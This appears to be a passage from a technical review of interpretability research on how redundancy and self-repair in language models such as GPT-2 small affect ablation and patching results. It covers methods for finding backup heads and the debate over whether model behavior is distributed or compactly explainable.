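The 2026 results also depend on the corrupted prompt. When it contains three unrelated names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second among all the heads in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when it only swaps the two names, this head and the other three induction heads drop out of the top 26. A swapped sentence still contains a repeated name, so corrupting a head that detects repeats changes little. But the method mattered less in Ye's sorting models, where the correlation between gradients and ablation was low with both mean ablation (0.27) and zero ablation (0.34).

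### The dispute over dormant pathways

Redundancy makes working components look inactive. Some researchers suspect that subspace patching, a more precise kind of patching, makes inactive components look active. It changes a layer's activations only along a chosen direction, which is supposed to represent one piece of information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how redundancy can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, units h1 and h3 both equal the input x, and h2 is always 0. The output is 2 × h2 + h3, so h1 has no effect, and on ordinary inputs the output comes entirely from h3.

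Now we run the network on an input of 1 and patch in values from an input of 3, but only along the direction halfway between h1 and h2.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, patched along the h1–h2 direction | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Input 1, h1 and h2 both replaced in full | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The patch produces exactly the output for an input of 3 because the variation in the disconnected unit h1 pushes the dormant unit h2 to a value it never takes in ordinary use. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction. Replacing both units in full changes nothing.

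Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern on the name task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it slightly, by 8%. On this view, the network doesn't produce the effect of the one-direction patch by itself.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. One reason to agree is that a pathway may be dormant only on the prompts the experimenter chose. Some backup heads contribute little to the name task but copy names in ordinary text, so an intervention that activates them reveals a real ability of the model. The comparison with the whole layer isn't decisive either. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same site.

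Even a small patch can produce an illusory effect. In the example, the patch changes h1 and h2 by only 1 each, while the two inputs differ by 2 in both h1 and h3. A more useful test, from Makelov and colleagues, is to remove the causally disconnected part of the direction and patch along the rest. If the effect persists, it probably isn't an illusion. Here only h2 remains, and it is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

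The two sides partly answer different questions. An effect through a dormant pathway is evidence about what the network could do with an altered activation. To show that the network uses that pathway on the original prompts, an experimenter also has to show that the pathway varies without intervention.

### What an ablation result licenses

If ablating a component changes nothing, the experimenter may conclude that the output doesn't depend on it while everything else is in place, under that kind of ablation and on those prompts. Irrelevance is a much stronger claim. Mueller recommends injecting a component's signal where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present. This finds both inputs of a simple OR gate, but it can fail when gates are combined. Consider

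output = (A OR B) AND C

Suppose an output depends on component C and on either A or B. Noising A alone changes nothing because B remains, and denoising A alone changes nothing because C is still corrupted, but removing A and B together destroys the output. A complete search would have to test every group of components, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

A large ablation effect shows that the output depends on the component under the test conditions, but other components may be just as necessary. For example, ablating either input of an AND gate removes the gate's whole output, so the two effects add up to twice that output. An effect can also depend on a combination of components. The two negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that this effect is only about half as large once S-inhibition head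 8.6 is removed.

The same caution applies to ablating whole circuits. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the name circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is working, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push toward the wrong name, and ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. Part of the damage from ablating the circuit therefore comes from heads outside it.

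A perfectly faithful circuit can still omit redundant inputs. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest such circuit contains every input of each AND and ADDER gate but only one input of each OR gate. Adding the other OR inputs would make the circuit larger without improving its faithfulness score, so a search for small, faithful circuits will discard them. In their experiments, circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, but removing the circuits found by the combined method did more damage to the model.

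Chen and colleagues measure completeness by that damage, which is a less strict test than comparing the circuit with the model after every possible removal. It has the reverse weakness, because a circuit can pass with only one input from each AND gate. Removing that input stops the gate, but a circuit with only that input couldn't perform the task. A circuit that passes just one of these tests may therefore be missing half of the components that matter, and which half depends on the test it passed.

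A faithful circuit with one input per OR gate can be enough to explain how the undamaged model gets its answer, but it is a poor guide to removing the behavior, because the model still has the inputs that the circuit left out.

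## Methods for finding the components that ablation misses

A complete search for the redundant parts that a circuit leaves out would have to ablate components in every combination, which would take far too long. On 48 prompts, Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds to ablate each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once, and 180 seconds for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. At those speeds, testing every group of a given size would take:

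| Heads per group | Groups in GPT-2 small | Time | Groups in Llama-3.1-8B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.9 seconds | 1,024 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 523,776 | 26 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours | 178 million | 1 year |
| 8 | 3.8 trillion | 2,400 years | 29 billion billion | 160 billion years |

Groups of eight are realistic, since the name task in GPT-2 small has three name movers and eight documented backups. The search is even larger for neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a 1,024-token prompt, so even ablating them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs of the model. Practical methods therefore either test a few well-chosen combinations or estimate the effects without running the ablations.

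### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues choose their combinations by starting from heads that researchers already know to be important. The analyst supplies these heads, called the primary set, and the method looks for heads that become more important without them. In the name task, the primary set is the three name movers. The steps are:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits and probabilities.
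2. Ablate each remaining head alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head as well and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

In symbols,

score = E(change with the primary set removed) − E(change with the primary set present)

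where E measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary:

E(v) = Σ pᵢ × (vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over the prompts

Here vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives it, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. So E is a variance in which likely tokens count for more. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. If ablating a head lowers one logit by 1 and leaves the other alone, E is 0.25. If it lowers that logit by 2 once the primary set is removed, E is 1, and the head's score is 0.75. A head that lowered both logits equally would correctly get an E of zero, because the probabilities wouldn't change.

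The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It also doesn't account for the direction of the effect, so a head that switched from helping to hurting by the same amount would score zero.

Excluding the three name movers leaves 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Each candidate requires two ablations and the primary set requires one, which makes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the intact run. The procedure took 5.7 seconds on 48 prompts in GPT-2 small and about six minutes in Llama-3.1-8B.

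A candidate can interact with each of the three name movers separately, with any pair of them or with all three, which makes seven interaction terms. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect on the logits, which the two ablations per candidate measure, is exactly the sum of all seven. Measuring only the three terms between the candidate and a single name mover would take 567 runs.

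The sum leaves out interactions among the candidates, though. Suppose heads A, B and D can each produce the answer alone, and the analyst knows only about A. With A removed, ablating either B or D changes nothing because the other still produces the answer, so both score zero. The analyst would have to add one of them to the primary set to expose the other, but the scores don't show which head to add.

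### Why dormant backups look irrelevant

The method removes the primary set because, as the previous section mentioned, measurements on the intact model can't always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. A backup head has activation b and an irrelevant head has activation n, both equal to 1 until an experimenter sets them to 0. The support for the answer is

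q + (1 − q) × b

The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula at all.

| | Primary set present | Primary set removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads intact | 1 | 1 |
| Backup ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head ablated | 1 | 1 |

Neither ablation has any effect in the middle column. The slope of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is also zero while the primary set is present. The two heads therefore have the same activation, slope and ablation effect, and differ only in the last column.

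The proof doesn't rule out finding backups in the intact model by other means, such as looking at what a head attends to or which heads are active together. Ranking the heads in intact GPT-2 small by how much attention they pay to the right name puts a documented backup above another head 96% of the time. But this only works if the analyst already knows what the backup should attend to.

### Results on the name task

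Gong and colleagues tested how well different rankings pick out the eight documented backups. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablation, intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
| GradDrop (explained below), intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Attribution patching, change after removal | 0.911 |
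| Co-activation with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| GradDrop, change after removal | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Direct contribution to the answer, change after removal | 0.971 |
| Conditional co-ablation with a ratio instead of a difference | 0.984 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's importance before and after the removal. Measuring importance only after the removal gives a score of 0.758, because heads that were already important also rank highly. Subtracting each head's pre-removal importance raises the score to 0.941. The same subtraction improves the gradient methods almost as much, so the choice of importance measure matters less.

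The comparison between 0.941 and 0.665 is also a little unfair, because GradDrop isn't given the identities of the name mover heads. Co-activation, the ranking by correlated output size described earlier, uses that information and reaches 0.93 without ablating anything. Much of its success comes from depth, though. Among heads in the last three layers, it scores 0.776, while conditional co-ablation scores 0.909. Xu proposed in 2026 to use co-activation to suggest circuits and ablation to test them.

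Even with a score of 0.941, many other heads rank near the top. Only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and the top 20 include six of the eight documented backups. The ratio version puts all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer the difference, partly because dividing by a very small initial effect is unstable.

Some of the apparent errors are probably correct detections. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative name movers do much of the repair, but neither is on the list of eight. A method therefore loses points for ranking one of them, head 10.7, highly, even though that head compensates for the removed ones. The list also came from an experiment that removed the name movers, so it may favor methods that do the same. To check this, Gong and colleagues built 20 alternative lists of weak name-copying heads using only the intact model.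 Conditional co-ablation scored between 0.970 and 0.992 on these lists, and single ablation scored between 0.394 and 0.483.

The result depends heavily on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random groups of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these groups as the primary set, average scores were about 0.40, worse than guessing. So the method doesn't just find heads that react to any disturbance of that size.

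The analyst doesn't need to know the whole primary set, since a single name mover was enough for a score of 0.94. Including wrong heads did more harm than leaving out correct ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A short list of well-established heads is therefore safer than a long, speculative one.

### Completing the circuit

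A better circuit should also do better on the completeness test described in the first section. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation to the circuit without backups cut the gap between circuit and model from 0.47 logits to 0.24, less than the 0.30 for the full documented circuit. Adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. (Earlier abstracts of the paper give other figures for this test.)

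But ranking heads only by their effect after the removal cut the gap further, to 0.18, even though just one of the top eight was a documented backup. Freezing those eight heads at their original outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal of the name movers, caused a loss of only 0.03 logits, which means they were hardly compensating. The gap compares two totals, so any heads that shift the circuit's response by the right amount will close it. The fall to 0.24 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the method has found the missing backups.

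With the name movers removed, Gong and colleagues also compared the effect of removing the selected heads with that of removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, which they describe as a close match, but the gap for random heads was only slightly larger, at 1.24. The match is better for the whole output distribution, where the divergence was 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for random ones.

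### Other circuits and models

Most circuits have no list of known backups to check against. Gong and colleagues instead used the freezing test to measure how much each head repairs. They did this for four primary sets in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate token heads), each with three kinds of prompt.

In 11 of these 12 cases, heads with higher scores tended to repair more, but the relationship was weak. The average rank correlation was 0.123, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, but 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. The 12 cases are also not fully independent, because they all use the same model and each primary set appears three times.

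The widest test covered eight other models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to continue a random token sequence they had already seen once. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, and each method added ten more heads. Gong and colleagues ablated all 14 and divided the resulting loss by the loss from ablating the same four induction heads plus ten random heads.

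Conditional co-ablation did more damage than random selection in all eight models. The table also shows the averages without Qwen2.5-7B, because that model's average was large enough to dominate the overall result.

| Method | Damage relative to random heads | Without Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional co-ablation | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| GradDrop | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| Single ablation | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| The next strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |

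GradDrop does slightly better than conditional co-ablation on both averages, and when Qwen2.5-7B is excluded, even single ablation does better. A method can score well on this test by finding heads that matter, whether or not they were dormant beforehand. The results therefore show that conditional co-ablation finds important heads in other models, but not that it finds backups there better than simpler methods do.

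### Correcting gradient estimates

Gradient methods need only one backward pass to estimate every component's effect, but self-repair can make those estimates wrong in several ways.

Kramár and colleagues studied cases in which a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. For example, a neuron might add 1.00 to the answer directly while later layers respond by subtracting 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' response by 11%, the estimated total effect is 1.00 − 0.999 = 0.001, which is a hundred times too small and makes the neuron look irrelevant.

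GradDrop corrects for cancellation between a neuron's effect and a later layer's compensation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which is equivalent to freezing the layer at its original output. When the blocked layer is the one that compensates, the cancellation disappears and the neuron's effect shows up. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel.

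The correction is fairly small for any one component. In a 12-layer model, if a single later layer exactly cancels a direct effect of 1, only the pass that blocks that layer gives a nonzero estimate. Kramár and colleagues divide the sum by the number of layers minus one, so the final estimate is 1/11, or about 0.09. This is enough to move a neuron up from the bottom of the ranking, but it's a poor measure of the effect.

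In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed on a prompt about cities and countries. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if later layers were canceling them. The third had no direct effect, so its cancellation must have taken a different form. Averaging over many prompts reduced GradDrop's benefit, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt.

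GradDrop is better at finding components like the name movers, whose large direct effects self-repair hides, than at finding the backups. A perfectly dormant backup has no effect to cancel and a slope of zero, so blocking other layers may not reveal it. This may be why GradDrop scored only 0.665 on the documented backups in the intact model, but 0.938 when Gong and colleagues compared its results before and after removing the name movers.

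Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found another source of self-repair, inside a single attention head. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, so they always add up to 1, and lowering the weight on one position raises the weight on others. When two positions hold the same information, removing either one can leave the head's output unchanged.

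For example, suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions holding the values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. If an experimenter suppresses the attention score for the first position, all the weight moves to the second, and the output is still 1. Only suppressing both changes it. The gradient misses both positions too, because the slope for position j is

sⱼ × Σ sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is an attention weight and g is how strongly the output depends on that weight. If every position with a substantial weight has the same g, the differences are zero and the slope nearly vanishes.

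To correct this, Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights during the backward pass, so that positions with different contents count for more. For example, with weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the slope for the first position is 0.49 × 0.02, or about 0.01. They use a temperature of 2, which changes the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 and raises the product to about 0.04. The true effect of suppressing both positions is much larger than either figure, but the first position no longer looks irrelevant.

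They also hold the normalization divisor fixed, which removes repair by rescaling, and halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query and by 5 to give a key, the attention score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the uncorrected gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the input's effect twice.

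On a benchmark with four tasks and four models, the combined method averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well circuits of different sizes perform, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task. A score above 1 means the circuits outperform the full model. On a second measure, which rewards circuits for matching the model, the method was about as good as existing ones. It also did slightly worse than patching every connection separately on the name task in GPT-2 small (2.24 against 2.30), even though backups are best documented there.

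Most of the improvement seems to come from the halving and the frozen normalization rather than the attention correction. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured how well the method identified the words that a model relied on. For Gemma-2 2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. Removing the attention correction lowered this to 0.53, unfreezing the normalization lowered it to 0.37, and removing the halving lowered it to 0.09. In some other models, removing the attention correction improved the results.

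Estimating a joint effect can also be a mistake. If a change to an early component affects only one of two redundant attention scores, the model will compensate, so the small individual effect is correct. Edin and colleagues assume that every change affects all the redundant scores, an assumption they call naive.

### Choosing a less disruptive replacement

Optimal ablation addresses almost the opposite problem, in which ablation makes a component look more important than it is. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways ablation can harm a model. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or enters a state that did not occur in training.

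Replacing a component's output with the least harmful constant is meant to reduce spoofing. Gradient descent finds this constant, starting from the mean output. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

On the name task, that extra damage accounts for most of the effect. For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation caused 33% as much loss as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Optimal ablation may also show self-repair more clearly, since a foreign value can cause unusual responses in later layers.

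Replacing a component's output with the constant that best preserves performance won't reveal redundant components. Later layers can still respond while the constant is being optimized, so the chosen value may help the backups take over. This is reasonable for measuring how well the model could do without the component. To find backups, the researcher would still have to remove several components together.

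### Averaging over combinations

With Shapley values, researchers can credit backup components without first choosing a primary set. In game theory, these values divide a team's winnings among its members by averaging what each one adds to every possible group. Ghorbani and Zou applied the idea to neural networks in 2020 with Neuron Shapley. If either of two heads is enough for an answer, each gets half of the credit, and an irrelevant head gets none. But the values don't show which head normally produces the answer, and calculating them exactly for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would involve 2¹⁴⁴ groups, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

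Random sampling makes this kind of average practical to compute. Kramár and colleagues patch many random groups of components, then subtract the average effect of the groups without a component from the average effect of the groups with it. They treat interactions between components as a source of error, but those interactions are useful for finding redundancy. If each component has a probability p of being in the group, either input of a two-way OR gate gets an average effect of p times the full effect, whereas single ablation would give it zero. With four redundant inputs, the average falls to p³ times the full effect, or one-eighth when p is 0.5, so highly redundant components are still hard to detect.

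Combining noising and denoising also needs no primary set and takes much less compute, but it can miss a redundant pair that depends on a third component, as the previous section explained. If the analyst knows one member of the pair, A, conditional co-ablation can find the other, B, because ablating B stops the output once A is removed. The third component was already essential, so its effect doesn't grow when A is removed and it doesn't appear as a backup.

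Freezing is most useful for checking candidate heads from another method, because it measures whether their response to the ablation matters. But a large loss alone doesn't show that a head is a backup. With the name movers removed, freezing GradDrop's top eight heads caused a loss of 1.36 logits, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups, although the two lists had no heads in common. The negative name movers may explain part of this, since a frozen negative head would keep suppressing the correct name at full strength.

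### Pruning and removing capabilities

Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. A program that ranks heads by their separate effects may rank every copy of a redundant mechanism low and remove them all. Removing the name movers and their backups together does about twice as much damage as their separate effects suggest. A safer program would remove one head at a time and then measure the rest again, so that the last remaining copy would rank as important. For GPT-2 small this would take at most 144 + 143 + … + 1 = 10,440 ablations, or about three and a half minutes at the speed above. For Llama-3.1-8B it would take about 26 hours, so removing heads in small batches would be more practical.

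Ablating the heads known to perform a task may not remove the capability, because the model may have other ways to do the task. Conditional co-ablation suggests ablating the known heads, finding the heads whose effects grow, ablating those too, and repeating. The measurements on the intact model can be reused, so each further round needs only one new scan. A round that finds no growth doesn't prove that the capability is gone, since two remaining backups can each compensate when the other is ablated.

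Gong and colleagues' results on the name task show how hard clean removal can be. In each case below, they ablated the three name movers and eight other heads, then measured how much the predictions on unrelated text differed from the intact model's.

| Other heads ablated | Correct answers | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71% | 0.09 |
| Top eight from conditional co-ablation | 78% | 0.14 |
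| Next eight from conditional co-ablation | 55% | 0.86 |
| Top eight from GradDrop | 18% | 0.47 |

Removing the best-matched backups left the model right on most prompts, while removing GradDrop's heads cut its accuracy to 18%. If a correct answer means preferring "Mary" to "John", guessing would be right half the time, so a model at 18% can still tell the two names apart and usually prefers the wrong one. Removing the next eight heads brought accuracy close to chance but caused the largest change on unrelated text. A test of whether a capability is gone therefore has to look for accuracy near chance, not just a large drop, and measure what else the removal damaged.

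## Whether redundancy means that behavior is spread across many mechanisms

GPT-2 small still got 71% of the name prompts right after Gong and colleagues ablated its three name movers and all eight documented backups. A behavior can survive an ablation for at least four reasons, and only one of them involves a second, different mechanism. Results like this therefore don't by themselves show that a behavior is spread throughout the network or that it has no short explanation.

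### Four reasons a behavior survives

The network may contain duplicates, such as two heads that read the same signal and do the same thing with it. It may have structurally different mechanisms that perform the same function. It may divide the task into small shares, so that losing any one of them has little effect. Or a later component may have been canceling part of the ablated component's output, and it cancels less once that output is gone.

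Biologists use the word degeneracy when structurally different elements can perform the same function. Edelman and Gally (2001) define it this way in *Degeneracy and Complexity in Biological Systems* and contrast it with redundancy among identical elements. For example, in 1999 Gödecke and colleagues bred mice without myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, and found that their hearts still worked. The mice had denser capillaries, stronger blood flow to the heart and more red blood cells, none of which is a copy of myoglobin.

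A spare copy of the myoglobin gene could also have protected the mice, but against fewer threats. A poison that disabled the myoglobin protein would make both copies useless, while the extra capillaries would still work. The comparison with language models is limited because a mouse can grow capillaries as it develops. A model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so any alternative must already be in the network.

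GPT-2 small has possible examples of both conditions. The name movers and the backups that most resemble them are nearly copies of each other. But the model detects a repeated name in two structurally different ways. Some heads attend directly to the first "John", while others attend to the word that followed it.

A numerical example shows which experiments can separate the four conditions. Suppose two components together add 2 logits of support for the right answer. If they are copies or use different mechanisms, either can supply all 2 logits, and having both adds nothing. If they contribute shares, each supplies 1. If they oppose each other, the first adds 5 and the second subtracts 60% of whatever the first adds, leaving 2. The table gives the change in support.

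| | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Halve the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate copies | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Different mechanisms | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Small shares | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Standing opposition | −2 | +3 | −2 | −1 |

Ablating redundant components gives the same results whether they are copies of one mechanism or different mechanisms. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to interfere with something that only one of the components depends on, or find inputs on which only one of them works.

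In the last row, removing the first component causes a drop of 2 logits instead of the 5 that it contributes directly, and the other 3 would count as repair under the self-repair formula. The clearest sign of opposition is that removing the second component improves the answer. The separate changes add up to +1, while the joint change is −2. Opposition can therefore also make a joint ablation do more damage than the separate ones predict, so that pattern alone doesn't establish that a model contains copies.

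An experimenter who counts right answers instead of measuring logits can easily mistake components that each contribute part of a behavior for redundant copies. If ten components each add 0.25 to the right answer's logit lead and the rest of the model reduces it by 1, the lead is 1.5. Removing any five components leaves a lead of 0.25, so every answer is still right and those five look dispensable. Removing seven makes the answers wrong, because the lead depended on the sum of all ten contributions.

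Weakening a component in steps shows whether the others respond gradually or switch on at some point. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* fitted straight lines to the responses of later components at three strengths of intervention. The lines predicted the responses at strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. That is good evidence against a switch in those components, but a straight line doesn't show that a component opposes the answer. The paper calls a component a counterweight if its support for the answer rises as the upstream signal falls, even if it already supported the answer. The backups in GPT-2 small also respond almost in a straight line, and they support the answer from the start.

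Real tasks can mix these conditions. On the name task, removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing each head alone, so the heads do not simply contribute separate shares of the behavior. The two negative name movers also work against the correct answer, and they do so less when the name movers are removed.

### From survival to "no compact account"

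The argument from redundancy to spread has four steps:

1. The behavior survives the removal of a component.
2. So other components can produce it.
3. So the model has several mechanisms for it.
4. So no compact account of the behavior exists.

A prediction can recover after a component is removed even if no other component produces it. For example, when a last-layer head in Pythia is removed, the final normalization rescales what is left. A prediction can also recover because heads that opposed the answer, like the negative name movers, now oppose it less. On the name task, other heads do add more to the answer, so in that case it is partly right to infer that other components produce it.

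Several components that produce the same output can still belong to one mechanism. The backups in GPT-2 small seem to receive much the same upstream signals as the name movers, so they may duplicate only the last step. They would then protect the model against losing a name mover, but not against losing the signal that determines which name the name movers avoid. When Wang and colleagues inverted the part of that signal that gives the repeated name's position, the model switched to preferring "John", even with every backup intact. This isn't conclusive, because the name movers were still active and may have been suppressing the backups. A better test would invert the signal after removing the name movers. If the backups found the answer independently, they would still favor "Mary".

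The argument is weakest where it infers that a behavior with several mechanisms has no compact explanation. An explanation of a circuit contains rules and a list of the components that follow them. For most of the name-copying heads, the rule "attend to the name that isn't marked as repeated, and copy it" covers nearly everything they do. Adding a twelfth such head makes the list longer but doesn't change the rule. The rule is enough to predict what the model will do with a new sentence, though removing the behavior requires the whole list.

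Even true degeneracy, where different mechanisms produce the same behavior, adds only one rule per mechanism to an account of that behavior. The account stops being compact when the behavior depends on many different rules, and counting the heads that survive an ablation doesn't measure how many rules there are.

### Arithmetic and facts

Arithmetic is the best-known case in which a model seems to use many rules for one task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) located the parts of several language models that handle simple sums and examined the individual neurons there. They found neurons that respond to a simple numerical pattern, such as an operand in a certain range, and promote the matching answers, but none that carried out the steps of an addition procedure. An unordered combination of these heuristics explained most of the models' accuracy.

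In an invented example, two neurons together pick out the exact answer to 47 + 36. One promotes every answer from 80 to 89, and the other promotes every answer that ends in 3, so only 83 gets both boosts. Neither neuron performs the addition, and the order in which they act doesn't matter.

This is strong evidence that the behavior is spread across many mechanisms, but the evidence doesn't come from redundancy. The neuron for the range can't replace the neuron for the last digit, so the two do different parts of the task. Overlap would provide some robustness, because a neuron that promotes 75 to 85 could partly cover for the loss of the one that promotes 80 to 89. The heuristics also fall into a few types, such as ranges and remainders, so they can be described with a handful of templates and a long table of numbers. That description is longer than the addition procedure taught in schools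 but much shorter than a list of every sum.

The same behavior also has a more compact description. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by combining positions on it. Both groups studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The two accounts may well describe one process at different levels, since a repeating, circular code for numbers might produce neurons that respond to particular remainders. If so, the number of mechanisms depends partly on whether the researcher describes neurons or the directions that groups of neurons write to.

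In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied factual recall by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. This could happen if the neurons were copies of one another, belonged to different mechanisms or each contributed a small share. Telling these possibilities apart would require checking whether the losses from separate changes add up to the loss from making those changes together.

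Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and they conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Because unrelated facts can share a neuron, the number of neurons behind a fact overstates how much of the model is used for that fact alone.

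### Many circuits for one behavior

Another argument that behavior is spread across many mechanisms is that if several incompatible circuits explain a behavior equally well, perhaps no single one is the right account. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, which computed simple logical functions such as XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true).

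Many circuits within one network each reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and a single circuit could have several logical interpretations. The researchers also started with candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them. More than one algorithm matched, and the same algorithm could match in more than one place.

Redundancy by itself would produce a lot of different circuits. The smallest faithful circuit for an OR gate with two inputs keeps just one of them, and either will do. If a network contains k such gates and they work independently, it has

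2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ᵏ

smallest faithful circuits. Ten gates give 1,024. All of them omit half of the redundant inputs, and one sentence replaces the lot: at each of these ten gates, either input is enough. A large number of circuits can therefore come from a fact about the network that is quite short.

That reply works for circuits that differ only in which parts they include. It doesn't help when two different algorithms fit the same network, because then the disagreement is about which intermediate steps the network computes. A stricter test, such as asking whether the explanation predicts the effect of every removal, would eliminate some of the candidates but perhaps not all. It is also unclear whether the problem gets worse in large models, since they have more places for an algorithm to fit but also far more behavior that an explanation has to match.

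### Algorithms that outlast their heads

The best evidence for compactness comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that carried out a step often changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Components with the same functions also appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes.

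This fits the study of grammatical agreement in Pythia-410M, where the most important heads changed in every run. At least for these tasks, a list of heads from one checkpoint would soon be out of date, but a description of the steps in the computation would still hold.

The tasks were simple, such as the name task, and researchers already had short algorithms for them. A stable algorithm would be harder to find for a behavior nobody has managed to describe, and a search that starts with known algorithms can't show how common such behaviors are.

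Some effects are also concentrated in very few places. In four models that judge statements true or false, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* traced 52.7–56.6% of the effect to one or two neurons. But a neuron can carry half of an effect because it collects the results of many earlier computations. Finding such a neuron therefore shows where the verdict passes through the model but doesn't explain how the model reached it.

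### The claim that networks are "already clean"

The case for compactness received a lot of attention in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are far easier to understand than researchers had thought. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Cammarata did some of the early work on interpreting neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

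Cammarata disputes the claim that superposition leads networks to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. He explains most other apparent mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

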